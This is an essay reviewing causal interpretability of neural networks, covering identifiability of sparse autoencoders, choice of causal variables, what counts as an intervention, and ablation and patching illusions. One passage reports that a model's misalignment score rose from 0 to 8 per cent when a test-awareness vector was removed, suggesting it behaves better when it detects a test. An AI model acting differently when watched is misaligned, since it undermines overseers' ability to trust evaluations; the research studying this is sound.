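Sparse autoencoders add the assumption that only a few coordinates are active at once, which excludes many remixings. A recording of speech alone has one active coordinate when written as (3, 0), but two when written as a sum and difference, (3, 3). The assumption doesn't exclude every remixing, because the dictionary has far more directions than the layer has dimensions. Suppose a map has three arrows: one step east, one step north, and a diagonal that goes one step east and one step north. We can reach the point two steps east and one north with two east arrows and a north arrow, or with one east arrow and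 the diagonal. Both routes use two kinds of arrow, so they are equally sparse. Barez and colleagues think such overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in language models.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, every sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same dictionary but identify different features in the same sentence. The features and their activations become nearly unique under certain conditions. Among other requirements, features that occur together must point in clearly different directions, and no two features may always occur together.

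### What variation can recover

Causal representation learning is the study of which extra evidence or assumptions make hidden variables recoverable. Researchers usually assume that an unknown function g turns hidden variables c, which a person could imagine changing, into observations x = g(c). They aim to recover c up to reordering and rescaling, so that each recovered coordinate corresponds to one variable. The extra information can come from interventions, natural variation across times or contexts, or restrictions on g or the variables, such as sparsity.

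Joshi and colleagues' main example is a method that two of them helped develop. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on the difference between a language model's activations for two texts. One text might describe a pretty pink round matte frame and the other an ugly grey round metallic one. The descriptions differ in three of their five concepts, and training the autoencoder doesn't require labels that identify those three.

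They assume that the activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac. Concepts that stay the same then cancel out:

δz = A_V δc_V

where V is the set of concepts that vary within at least some pairs, δc_V is the change in those concepts, and δz is the change in the activations. If each concept in V has its own effect on the activations and the changes are varied enough, an autoencoder that restores every δz perfectly must recover the concept changes up to some linear mixture. That is not enough for steering, because each learned direction could still change every concept in V. To exclude mixtures, they limit the average number of active coordinates to the average number of concepts that change in a pair.

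Suppose only sentiment and topic vary, and each pair of texts differs in one or the other. The limit on active coordinates is then 1. Separate coordinates for sentiment and topic meet this limit, but their sum and difference do not, because both are active whichever concept changes. If every pair instead differs in both sentiment and topic, the limit rises to 2, and the sum and difference meet it too. The autoencoder may then learn either version, so a researcher who steers with a coordinate labelled "sentiment" may also change the topic.

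The proof therefore requires that, for any two concepts, each changes in some pair where the other stays the same. The researcher needs some pairs in which sentiment changes and topic doesn't, so more pairs of the old kind would not help. For Joshi and colleagues, identifiability is useful in practice because a researcher can learn from it which assumption to check and what failure to expect if that assumption is false.

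Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They compared it with ordinary sparse autoencoders and with linear probes, which had the advantage of labelled data. A score of 1 means the learned coordinates match the labelled concepts perfectly, apart from order and scale.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
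|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, change of language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The new method did much better than ordinary autoencoders on simple data with correlated concepts, where its guarantee matters most. It had almost no advantage on refusal.

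The experiments also depart from the theory. The proof assumes that the researcher knows how many concepts vary, which nobody knows for real text, so Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues gave the autoencoder as many coordinates as the activations have dimensions. When they used more coordinates than varying concepts in a separate test, the match with the labelled concepts became substantially worse. Steering nevertheless became more accurate, so it evidently does not always require one coordinate per concept to work well.

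Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may only require recovering groups of related coordinates, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering individual ones. They also stress that neither recovering a variable nor finding it with a probe shows that the network uses it.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider what happens when a researcher can recover only groups, or blocks, of coordinates. They study causal abstractions in which each concept has its own block. Remixing coordinates within blocks preserves every such abstraction, provided the researcher keeps track of which block belongs to which concept, but remixing across blocks, beyond simple reordering, breaks at least one. For example, suppose x1 and x2 are coordinates that each take the value 0 or 1 and stand for a concept, and replace x1 with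 y1, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise. To set x1 to 0, a researcher must now set y1 to the current value of x2, so writing a fixed value into y1 no longer sets the concept.

### Whether the hidden variables have to exist

The usual guarantees are about recovering c, the set of true concepts, but a critic can object that a language model may contain no such set. Nobody wrote one into the model or has a list to check the results against. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and say that identifiability shows what structure a researcher can recover from the evidence, not what entities exist.

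Joshi and colleagues borrow the idea of an affordance from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it to mean what an object makes possible for someone who interacts with it. If one of two iron filings is magnetised, someone who can only look at them, weigh them and pick them up cannot tell them apart, but someone with a magnet can. Similarly, someone who has only seen sentiment and topic change together has no basis for treating them as separate variables, though new data might provide one. Joshi and colleagues count two descriptions of a network as equivalent if they agree under every interaction available to the researcher. They compare hidden variables to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry in different ways.

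Nelson and colleagues call a sparse autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs, given unlimited data, would produce nearly the same features and activations, apart from order and sign. Researchers can test this without a list of true concepts. If runs disagree, they cannot all have found the true concepts. But agreement shows only that the result is stable, since every run might learn the same blend of sentiment and topic.

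The appeal to affordances is a reasonable account of what the results mean, but the proofs still depend on their assumptions. The guarantee for sparse shift autoencoders requires the activations to be a linear function of some set of variables that change in enough different combinations. If a network has no such structure, the guarantee doesn't apply, even if the variables are called coordinates. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used the model's last layer partly because the theoretical case for linearity is stronger there. Other researchers prefer to choose variables for their usefulness and judge them by results.

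### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from the person who has to understand the model. They complain that existing definitions of interpretability do not tell anyone how to test for it or design for it. They propose to define it by symmetries, transformations that preserve some structure, and suggest that four are enough:

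- **Inference equivariance:** a user who translates the input into their own terms and predicts the answer gets the same result as someone who runs the model and translates its output.
- **Information invariance:** the model keeps what matters for the task and discards the rest, such as the brightness of single pixels.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** the translation preserves meaning, so what counts as "red" for the model is also red for the user.
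- **Structural invariance:** the model has a form that the user can reason about.

The last condition makes the answer depend on the user. For example, if a model tends to output "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is "yes", a student who can only think in weighted sums of the inputs can't predict its output, but a researcher who can add a term for both inputs being "yes" can.

These conditions exclude several popular methods. According to Barbiero and colleagues, standard feature attribution fails information invariance because it works on the original inputs, and sparse autoencoders fail structural invariance. The definition does not include causal notions such as interventions and counterfactuals, which appear only later as kinds of inference that a user can perform on an interpretable model.

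Some authors think interpretability can have no universal definition because it depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four symmetries refer to the user. Others might object that four symmetries are too few, and Barbiero and colleagues reply that researchers can add more. This makes the framework flexible, but also makes it hard to see what would refute the claim that four are enough.

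Joshi and colleagues see the proposal as partly complementary to their own. A symmetry specifies which changes of description should leave an explanation intact, while identifiability concerns which descriptions the evidence cannot tell apart. They object that Barbiero and colleagues do not show how breaking a symmetry makes existing methods fail. They also warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only where human concepts apply and miss other structure that affects the model's behaviour.

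This warning matters most to people examining an existing network, since its most important variables may have no human name. People designing a new model can require it to use human concepts from the start, but the full set of conditions is still hard to meet. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which aims to design methods from symmetries, reports that existing methods build some of these symmetries into a model's architecture but never all.

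## The view that variables are chosen by people and judged by use

Someone has to decide what the human concepts are before a designer can require a model to use them. A causal model starts from a list of variables, but the theory of causal models has no procedure for choosing them. The fifth view is that people choose the variables to suit a purpose and should judge the choice by whether the explanation serves that purpose. Much of the argument began in medicine, where researchers disagree about which quantities can be causes.

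### Whether obesity kills

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán doubts that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is a good scientific question. In *Does water kill?* (2016), he discusses consistency, a condition that must hold before anyone can interpret an estimate as a causal effect. Roughly, every way of setting a variable to a given value must lead to the same outcome. Weight seems to fail this condition. A person can reach a body mass index of 20 through exercise, dieting or liposuction, which affect health differently, and an observational study does not record which method the person used.

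*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes an earlier paper in which Hernán and Sarah Taubman concluded that the outcome a person would have had at a given body mass index "is too vague a concept". The article objects that, by this reasoning, high blood pressure and inherited gene variants would not count as causes either, and epidemiologists could study only interventions.

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl rejects this conclusion. He argues that do(obesity = x) sets the level of obesity and leaves everything else alone, even if no person could do this. In his view, diet and exercise only approximate this intervention. He grants that body mass index is a coarse proxy for obesity, which would ideally be represented by a list of many factors.

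*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) explains how two studies of weight loss could disagree even if obesity has a single, definite effect. In an example with invented numbers, an exercise programme and a diet produce the same weight loss, but exercise prevents five deaths per thousand people and the diet prevents three. If exercise prevents two of those five deaths in ways unrelated to weight, and the diet works only through weight loss, then the weight loss itself prevents three deaths per thousand in both studies. The studies disagree because exercise violates Woodward's condition that an intervention affect the outcome only through the variable it sets.

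Dong concedes that the data needed for this subtraction may not exist, and that body fat may act in such varied ways that it has no single effect. Either would justify Hernán and Taubman's doubts. Dong also thinks the choice of variable depends on the study. A government designing a health programme may do better with diet and exercise, which it can influence. Someone forecasting a country's death rate over several decades may prefer obesity, which is easier to measure and combines the effects of many habits.

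### Two kinds of cholesterol

Total cholesterol is a worse variable than obesity, because even a perfect intervention on it can have several different effects. As Rubenstein and colleagues' example showed, two diets can produce the same total with different amounts of LDL and HDL. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), ask what researchers can learn if they do not know that the two components exist. Their figures, which are invented, give the following picture:

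| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Among people with medium total cholesterol, 61 per cent have heart disease. But when a doctor brings a patient's total to medium, the risk is 10 per cent if HDL is the high component and 80 per cent if LDL is. A randomised trial would not reveal this difference. If the trial's drug raised HDL and lowered LDL, researchers would find a risk of 10 per cent and could not tell from the results that another drug could produce the same total with a risk of 80 per cent. Spirtes and Scheines consider such a single figure misleading, and would rather report the whole range, answer "can't tell", or assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching the total.

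The subtraction that might make obesity a usable variable does not work for total cholesterol. Dong points out that changing total cholesterol while holding HDL fixed is just changing LDL. The remedy is to replace total cholesterol with its two components, HDL and LDL.

Total cholesterol would be a good variable if the risk of disease were 10 per cent when HDL and LDL are both low, 30 per cent when only one is high, and 80 per cent when both are high. Every way of setting the total to "medium" would then give a risk of 30 per cent. But the total could still be a bad variable for studying a different disease. In the same example, a second disease affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of people with low HDL, so the effect of setting the total to "medium" depends on which component is high.

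A researcher who has never heard of HDL can sometimes detect the difference. With the risks in the table, 36 per cent of people with medium cholesterol and the second disease get heart disease, compared with 77 per cent of those without the second disease, because the second disease is a sign of high HDL. With the alternative risks, the two rates are equal. Spirtes and Scheines show that, under their assumptions, a researcher who finds that the two diseases are independent among people with the same total cholesterol can read the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease directly from the records. If the two diseases remain related, the answer is "can't tell", because a hidden common cause could also explain the relation.

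*Variable Definition and Independent Components*, by Casini, Moneta and Capasso, develops another way to detect badly defined variables, by splitting the data into statistically independent components. So although causal inference cannot supply the initial list of variables, it can provide evidence that some of them are badly defined.

### Criteria for choosing

Woodward treats the choice of variables as a choice of means to an end. If the end is causal explanation, some variables serve it better than others. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists the seven criteria that Woodward proposed in 2016. In plainer words, they are:

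- It is clear what would happen if someone intervened on the variable.
- Changing it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
- Someone could in principle change it whatever values the other variables have.
- Once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can tell us anything more about it. (This is the causal Markov condition.)
- The variables allow causal relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible.
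- Those relationships remain stable when background conditions change.
- The resulting causal graph correctly shows what depends on what.

Given the risks in the table, total cholesterol fails the second criterion. A model that includes the total alongside LDL and HDL also fails the third, because nobody can change the total without changing LDL or HDL.

Rice accepts these criteria for causal modelling but thinks they leave out the main practical limits on scientists, which are their available measurements and mathematical techniques. A variable in a successful model may therefore be only the best one available, and the model's success is weak evidence that the variable matches a real division in nature.

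In *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, Greene (2020) argues that Woodward's criteria are hard to apply to the disputed concepts of social science. Race, one of Dong's examples, shows why, because people disagree about whether ancestry is part of it. If it is, an intervention on a girl's race would also have to change the race of her ancestors; otherwise, it would leave them as they are. An experiment can't settle whether the word "race" covers ancestry.

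### Truthfulness and the unit of reasoning

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a 2026 blog post, applies these doubts to language models. Its example is the claim that an attention head, a small component that moves information between positions in a text, causes a model to be truthful. A researcher can overwrite the head's activations exactly, but it is much less clear what intervening on truthfulness would mean. Being truthful could mean saying only what is true or saying only what the model has good evidence for, and an edit that produced one might not produce the other.

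Truthfulness is less well defined than total cholesterol, which is at least a known sum. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* proposes that a variable is good if every way of setting it in a more detailed model has the same effect. The detailed model needs the same justification, and so on down to a level that people already trust, such as physics or computation. A network's code is such a level, but it doesn't specify which activations amount to truthfulness. An alignment map can provide a candidate, but according to the 2026 post, researchers also choose the limits on such maps, and only human judgement can validate those choices.

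A similar problem arises when researchers study the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They disagree about whether the unit of causation is a token (a word or part of a word), a sentence or a whole step of reasoning. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the price of three pens at £2 each, and the model's reasoning includes the sentence "Ann buys three pens." Deleting the sentence may not change the answer, because the model can find the number in the question. But replacing "three" with "four" may change it from £6 to £8. Whether this part of the reasoning matters therefore depends on the unit and on what the researcher does to it.

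According to the post, only a person inspecting examples can judge whether a unit is sensible. This seems too strong, because researchers could also compare units by Woodward's criteria. For instance, they could check whether the effects of changing sentences are more stable across problems than the effects of changing tokens. They would still have to decide how much stability matters compared with, say, detail.

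### Definitions that others can check

The remedy in *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* is inspired by John Snow, the doctor who investigated cholera in London in 1854. Snow went door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water. The statistician David Freedman later used the case to argue that no statistical technique can replace this kind of legwork.

For language models, people start by defining a variable in ordinary language. "Helpfulness" is one such variable. The post counts a narrower version as a separate variable, in which an answer must meet the user's request without adding to the model provider's legal risk.

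A second language model then judges whether a text fits the definition, so anyone with the same model and wording can repeat the measurement. People check a sample of its labels, and someone who disagrees can go through a hundred texts and refine the wording. Researchers should publish this labelling procedure as well as their code, and according to the post, the procedure is the more valuable of the two.

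These steps make a variable repeatable and disagreements about it visible, but they do not establish that the network uses it. Because the definitions apply to text, a label for truthful answers can be well checked even if no part of the network computes truthfulness.

Text-level variables also need interventions, and rewriting a text to change one attribute usually changes others. The post's example of a way to handle this is RATE, a method Reber, Richardson and colleagues published in 2025 for measuring how attributes of an answer affect its score from a reward model, a predictor that grades a chatbot's answers during training. Simply comparing scores before and after a language model rewrites an answer to change the attribute can mislead, because the rewriter may also correct spelling or tidy the layout, and those changes may affect the score too.

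RATE rewrites the answer twice, the second time to restore the original attribute, and compares the two rewrites with each other. Here is an invented example in which length adds 1 point to the score and tidiness adds 2:

| Version | Length | Layout | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Long | Untidy | 6 |
| First rewrite | Short | Tidy | 7 |
| Second rewrite | Long | Tidy | 8 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that length lowers the score by 1. Both rewrites are tidy, so comparing them correctly shows that length raises the score by 1. The researcher doesn't need to list everything the rewriter might change by accident, but the correction works only if those changes are alike in both rewrites. If the rewriter became more polite only when lengthening a text, the comparison would count the effect of politeness as an effect of length.

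### Judging methods by proxy tasks

A more radical way to judge variables by use is to ask only whether a method accomplishes a task. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which have measurable results and which researchers choose because success should bring them closer to the real goal. The team recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail.

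*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, gives an example of what simple methods can do. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment on a test, but a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness from Claude's activations, the score rose to 8 per cent. They could therefore learn, without a full account of the network, that the first score might understate the model's misalignment.

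Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. The rise to 8 per cent has at least two possible explanations. Subtracting the vector may have stopped the model from detecting the test, so that it behaved as it does when it detects no test, or it may have disrupted the model in a way that makes bad behaviour more likely. The new score is much evidence about ordinary use only if the first explanation is correct. Researchers can test the second by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size and checking whether the score rises as much.

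To support their reply, Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and probes on sparse autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data. They concede that methods without guarantees may be good enough for exploration, and that some uses need only weak guarantees. For example, a linear classifier that separates two groups of activations still works after any invertible linear change of coordinates, provided its boundary is transformed to match. But they think safety-critical uses require knowing why a method works and when it will fail.

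Another objection to the pragmatic approach is that a proxy may stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the approach, calls this the approach's central gap. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that research judged by near-term tasks may miss the most important discoveries, because nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed.

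Joshi and colleagues' requirement is less demanding than it first appears, because researchers don't have to choose between two explanations that agree on both the proxy and the real goal. That choice makes no practical difference. A pragmatist can also rule out rivals by using several dissimilar proxies. The two sides still disagree about how researchers should find the rivals that matter. Joshi and colleagues want to derive them from stated assumptions before deployment, while a pragmatist relies more on further tests, which can miss a rival that nobody thought to test for.

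### Whether a chosen variable makes the claim subjective

Woodward argues that causal claims don't depend on what people care about, even though people choose the variables. A researcher's goals determine which question to ask, but once the goal is fixed, the system determines which variables serve it and what effects they have. In the cholesterol example, someone chose to add LDL and HDL together, but it is a fact about the imagined patients that the total has no single effect on heart disease, whatever a researcher might have hoped.

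Philosophers still disagree about whether "X causes Y" is complete without naming a set of variables. Woodward first defined causation relative to such a set and later removed the restriction for the most general kind of cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends his original definition, which treats causal concepts as tools for reasoning about how people could manipulate things.

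The argument in the 2026 post conflicts with Woodward less sharply than its title suggests. Its author accepts that researchers can test and refute causal claims once they have fixed their variables and assumptions, and says in the comments that the argument does not condemn science in general. Joshi and colleagues concede that human choices enter every method, through the kinds of variation it relies on and how people interpret its results.

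They differ over how much a formal guarantee adds. According to the post, the assumptions behind such guarantees are further subjective choices, which people can assess only by looking at examples. But data can contradict the consequences of some of these assumptions, as data on the two illnesses did for total cholesterol. That check was possible only because someone had recorded a second disease related to HDL, in addition to heart disease.

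## What counts as an intervention on a network

In an experiment on cholesterol, researchers change people's diets or give them drugs, but the causal model being tested contains only operations such as do(X = x). The researchers have to decide which operation each diet or drug corresponds to. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a causal model makes no testable predictions about actions until someone makes this decision, and that researchers often leave it implicit.

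They begin with an imaginary dialogue in which Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, that rise and fall together. Sofia is sure that A causes B. If she is right, setting B to 5 should leave A unchanged, with an average of 0. If B caused A, the average of A would move to 2.5. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5 and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. When he finally gets B at 5 with A unchanged, she takes it as proof that she was right.

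Sofia may be right, but Omar's experiment can't show it, because she counts an action as an intervention on B only if the result matches her prediction. Someone who believed that B causes A could use the same rule to dismiss Omar's last experiment as an intervention on both A and B.

### Actions and interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues keep four things apart:

- The actions people can take, each with the distribution of measurements it produces. One of them is to leave the system alone.
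- A representation, which consists of the quantities of interest, computed from the measurements.
- A causal model with one variable for each of these quantities.
- An interpretation, which lists the interventions in the model that each action counts as carrying out. The list may be empty.

A model is valid under an interpretation if every action the interpretation counts as an intervention has the results the model predicts for that intervention. Under Sofia's rule, every model that fits the observational data is valid, whichever way its arrows point.

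The rule is hard to avoid, because it follows from four requirements that all sound reasonable:

- If an action has the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the researcher has listed.
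- An action that creates new dependences between the variables does not count as an intervention.

Suppose an action changes something and counts as intervention d. It creates no new dependences, so some intervention b, perhaps a complicated one on several variables, reproduces its results exactly. If the researcher adds b to the list, the action counts as b because the results match. It also still counts as d, because that doesn't depend on what else is on the list. An action can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so b and d must have the same prediction. The model's prediction for d is therefore correct, whatever the action did.

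The way out is to give up at least one requirement. The main options are:

| An action counts as an intervention on a variable if | What can refute the model |
|---|---|
| Its results match the model's prediction (Sofia's rule) | Nothing |
| It cuts the variable off from its usual causes, and the other variables still depend on theirs | An action that also alters how another variable depends on its causes |
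| It sets the variable as intended, whatever else it changes | An action that changes several variables at once |
| It is the simplest action that sets the variable as intended | A wrong prediction for the simplest action |

The third rule in the table can be too strict. Suppose people in a smoking study take up exercise to protect their hearts. They have smoked as intended, so their results could refute a correct model of smoking. Counting only the simplest action would exclude them, but that requires a definition of "simple".

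Jørgensen and colleagues show why this matters with a game that has six places, numbered 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd numbers win and even numbers lose. A player who chooses at random among the places on the left wins two thirds of the time, so a model might predict that going left gives a two-thirds chance of winning. If the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, a random choice among places 1, 2 and 3, the prediction is correct. If the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, and place 2 is nearest, the player always lands on 2 and loses, so the prediction is wrong.

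### Why networks are an exception, and where the exception ends

Causal abstraction leads to the same kind of regress as the choice of variables, because someone must say which actions count as interventions on the more detailed model. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that in a neural network the regress stops at the activations. Overwriting an activation is unambiguous, and engineers built the network as a causal model, so even Sofia's rule causes no problem there.

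The same ambiguity arises when a claim is about something other than activations. For example, developers who want a more honest language model can train it on human ratings or on a set of written principles, and researchers have no shared convention for deciding whether these are the same intervention.

Even an abstraction that meets a formal definition can mislead someone who interprets interventions differently. Suppose a system has one variable that takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and we describe it with two binary digits. The digits are independent as long as nobody intervenes. But experimenters can only set the original variable, which fixes both digits at once. Setting it to 1, for example, makes both digits 0. The two-digit description satisfies one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions because their translation treats this action as an intervention on both digits.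 Someone who treats it as an intervention on the second digit alone will wrongly expect the first to stay random. Similarly, an edit to a network's "honesty" could also change a second concept.

### Variables that definitions tie together

Some variables cannot be set separately even in principle. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives the example of a day's 24 hours divided among four activities. Nobody can change the hours spent on one activity without changing the hours spent on another. If someone exercises more and works less, it is unclear whether they intervened on exercise or on work.

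The usual advice is to keep logically related variables out of the same model. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) illustrates this with one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly. A standard causal model allows an intervention that sets the first to "no" and the second to "yes", but Martha can't say "hello" loudly without saying it.

But researchers sometimes need both variables. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) therefore adds a set of permitted states to the causal model and no longer requires an equation for every variable. In one example, a patient gets heatstroke if the temperature reaches 40 degrees Celsius. The weather determines the Celsius variable, which is currently 35. The constraint is that Fahrenheit must equal 1.8 times Celsius plus 32, so it is currently 95. If someone sets Fahrenheit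 to 104, the equation for Celsius still gives 35, which breaks the constraint. No permitted state satisfies the model, so it gives no useful answer.

To solve this, Beckers and colleagues introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation, so that only the constraints and the other variables determine it. If we disconnect Celsius and set Fahrenheit to 104, Celsius becomes 40 and the patient gets heatstroke.

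Disconnecting also shows when an intervention is incomplete. They describe a point on a plane by its horizontal position X, its vertical position Y, its distance from the origin and its angle. Take the point X = 3, Y = 4, which is 5 units from the origin, and set X to 4:

| What stays fixed | New Y | New distance |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | 4 | 5.66 |
| Angle | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| Distance | 3 | 5 |

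All three set X to 4, and the instruction "set X to 4" does not specify which one to use. The same ambiguity arises in a network if a researcher treats the sum of two activations as a variable alongside the activations themselves. Raising the sum by 2 could mean raising the first activation by 2, raising the second by 2, or raising each by 1. These edits may have different effects if a later layer also uses the first activation by itself.

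The formalism requires a researcher to specify what stays fixed, but it doesn't determine what should. If the researcher disconnects both activations, the model allows every pair of values with the right sum, which is the kind of ambiguous manipulation that Spirtes and Scheines studied. Beckers and colleagues also leave open how to determine systematically which interventions are meaningful.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

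Ablation raises the same problem in daily practice because its result depends on what replaces the activation, as the example of a neuron that always equals 5 showed. The replacement can be zero, the activation's average or its value on another input. Researchers call the last option resampling if they draw the other input at random.

If the activation varies between inputs, the three replacements can each give a different result. Suppose a network's score is a + max(0, n − 1), where a and n are two activations, and n is 0 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half. On the input under study, a is 3 and n is 4, so the score is 6. A researcher proposes that a alone is the circuit, and tests this by keeping a and ablating n.

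| Replacement for n | Score | Apparent effect of n | Share of the score that the circuit keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Average (2) | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Resampled (0 or 4) | 3 or 6, on average 4.5 | 1.5 | 75% |

The circuit keeps half or three quarters of the score, depending only on the replacement. As before, zeroing measures what n contributes in total, and resampling measures what it contributes by distinguishing this input from others. Replacing n with its average, 2, is harder to interpret because n is never 2 on any input. Averaging would give the same result as resampling if the score were a linear function of n, but the max function makes it nonlinear.

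Real circuits are sensitive in the same way. Joseph Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that scores for published circuits in language models changed greatly with seemingly minor changes to the ablation method. They concluded that such scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found that estimates from patching also include interactions between components, which grow with the distance between the original activations and their replacements. Researchers comparing two circuits should therefore use the same replacement for both, and a ranking under one kind of ablation may not hold under another.

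### Mixing two natural states

Resampling can combine values that would not naturally occur together, even though each one comes from a real run of the network. Feature attribution has a similar problem, since combining one applicant's age with another's driving licence can produce an impossible applicant.

Satchel Grant and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two activations and its natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Patching every possible pair of natural states will eventually produce a state outside the original shape, unless that shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

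Grant and colleagues then looked for such divergence in three common methods. The first adds the average difference between two classes to the activations, the second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is distributed alignment search (DAS). They measured how far they would have to move the altered states, on average, to make them match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two samples of natural states. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

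### A direction that no input uses

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed how an unnatural state can make a false explanation look correct. They studied subspace patching, in which a researcher copies only the part of the state that lies along a chosen direction. A network with three hidden units is enough to explain the geometry:

- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
- Output: y = 2·h2 + h3

The network returns its input, which reaches the output only through h3. The unit h1 also carries the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The unit h2 could affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning it has the same value on every input. In this example, the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

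| Copied from the source | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row the direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The state's component along it is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source. Adding the difference, 4/√2, along this direction raises h1 and h2 by 2 each, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

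The same thing happens for every pair of inputs. If the source is x′, the patch sets h2 to (x′ − x)/2, so the output is x′ − x + x = x′. The direction therefore has perfect interchange intervention accuracy, although the network does not use it on any input. DAS could find this direction with only a rotation. The patch uses the difference in h1 to activate h2, which is otherwise always 0.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention is not faulty merely because it uses directions that have no effect on later computation, as summarised in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). According to Liu and Chen, Wu and colleagues also disputed how often the illusion arises in practice.

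A simpler network shows that a component with no effect on the output is not a sign of an illusion. Let h1 = x, h2 = x and y = h1. The direction (1, 1)/√2 again combines a unit that affects the output with one that does not. Copying the value along this direction from source 5 into base 1 gives the hidden state (5, 5), which is the network's state on input 5. The patch in the first network was misleading because it gave h2 a value that no input produces.

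Checking for dormant directions does not rule out every illusion of this kind. Sutter and colleagues describe "parasite features", which link two unrelated directions that both vary on ordinary inputs.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A patch can produce an unnatural state without changing the output. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and a patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer's result is unchanged. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless to claims about the computation as a whole, though it could still mislead someone who studies individual weights. They also describe a direction along which only the sign of the state's value affects the output. A patch may give that value a size that never occurs alongside the rest of the state, but the output stays the same as long as the sign does.

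They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that appears only in some contexts. Their example has four activations feeding three units:

- u1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network outputs "A" if its units' values add up to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

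| State | Activations | u1, u2, u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
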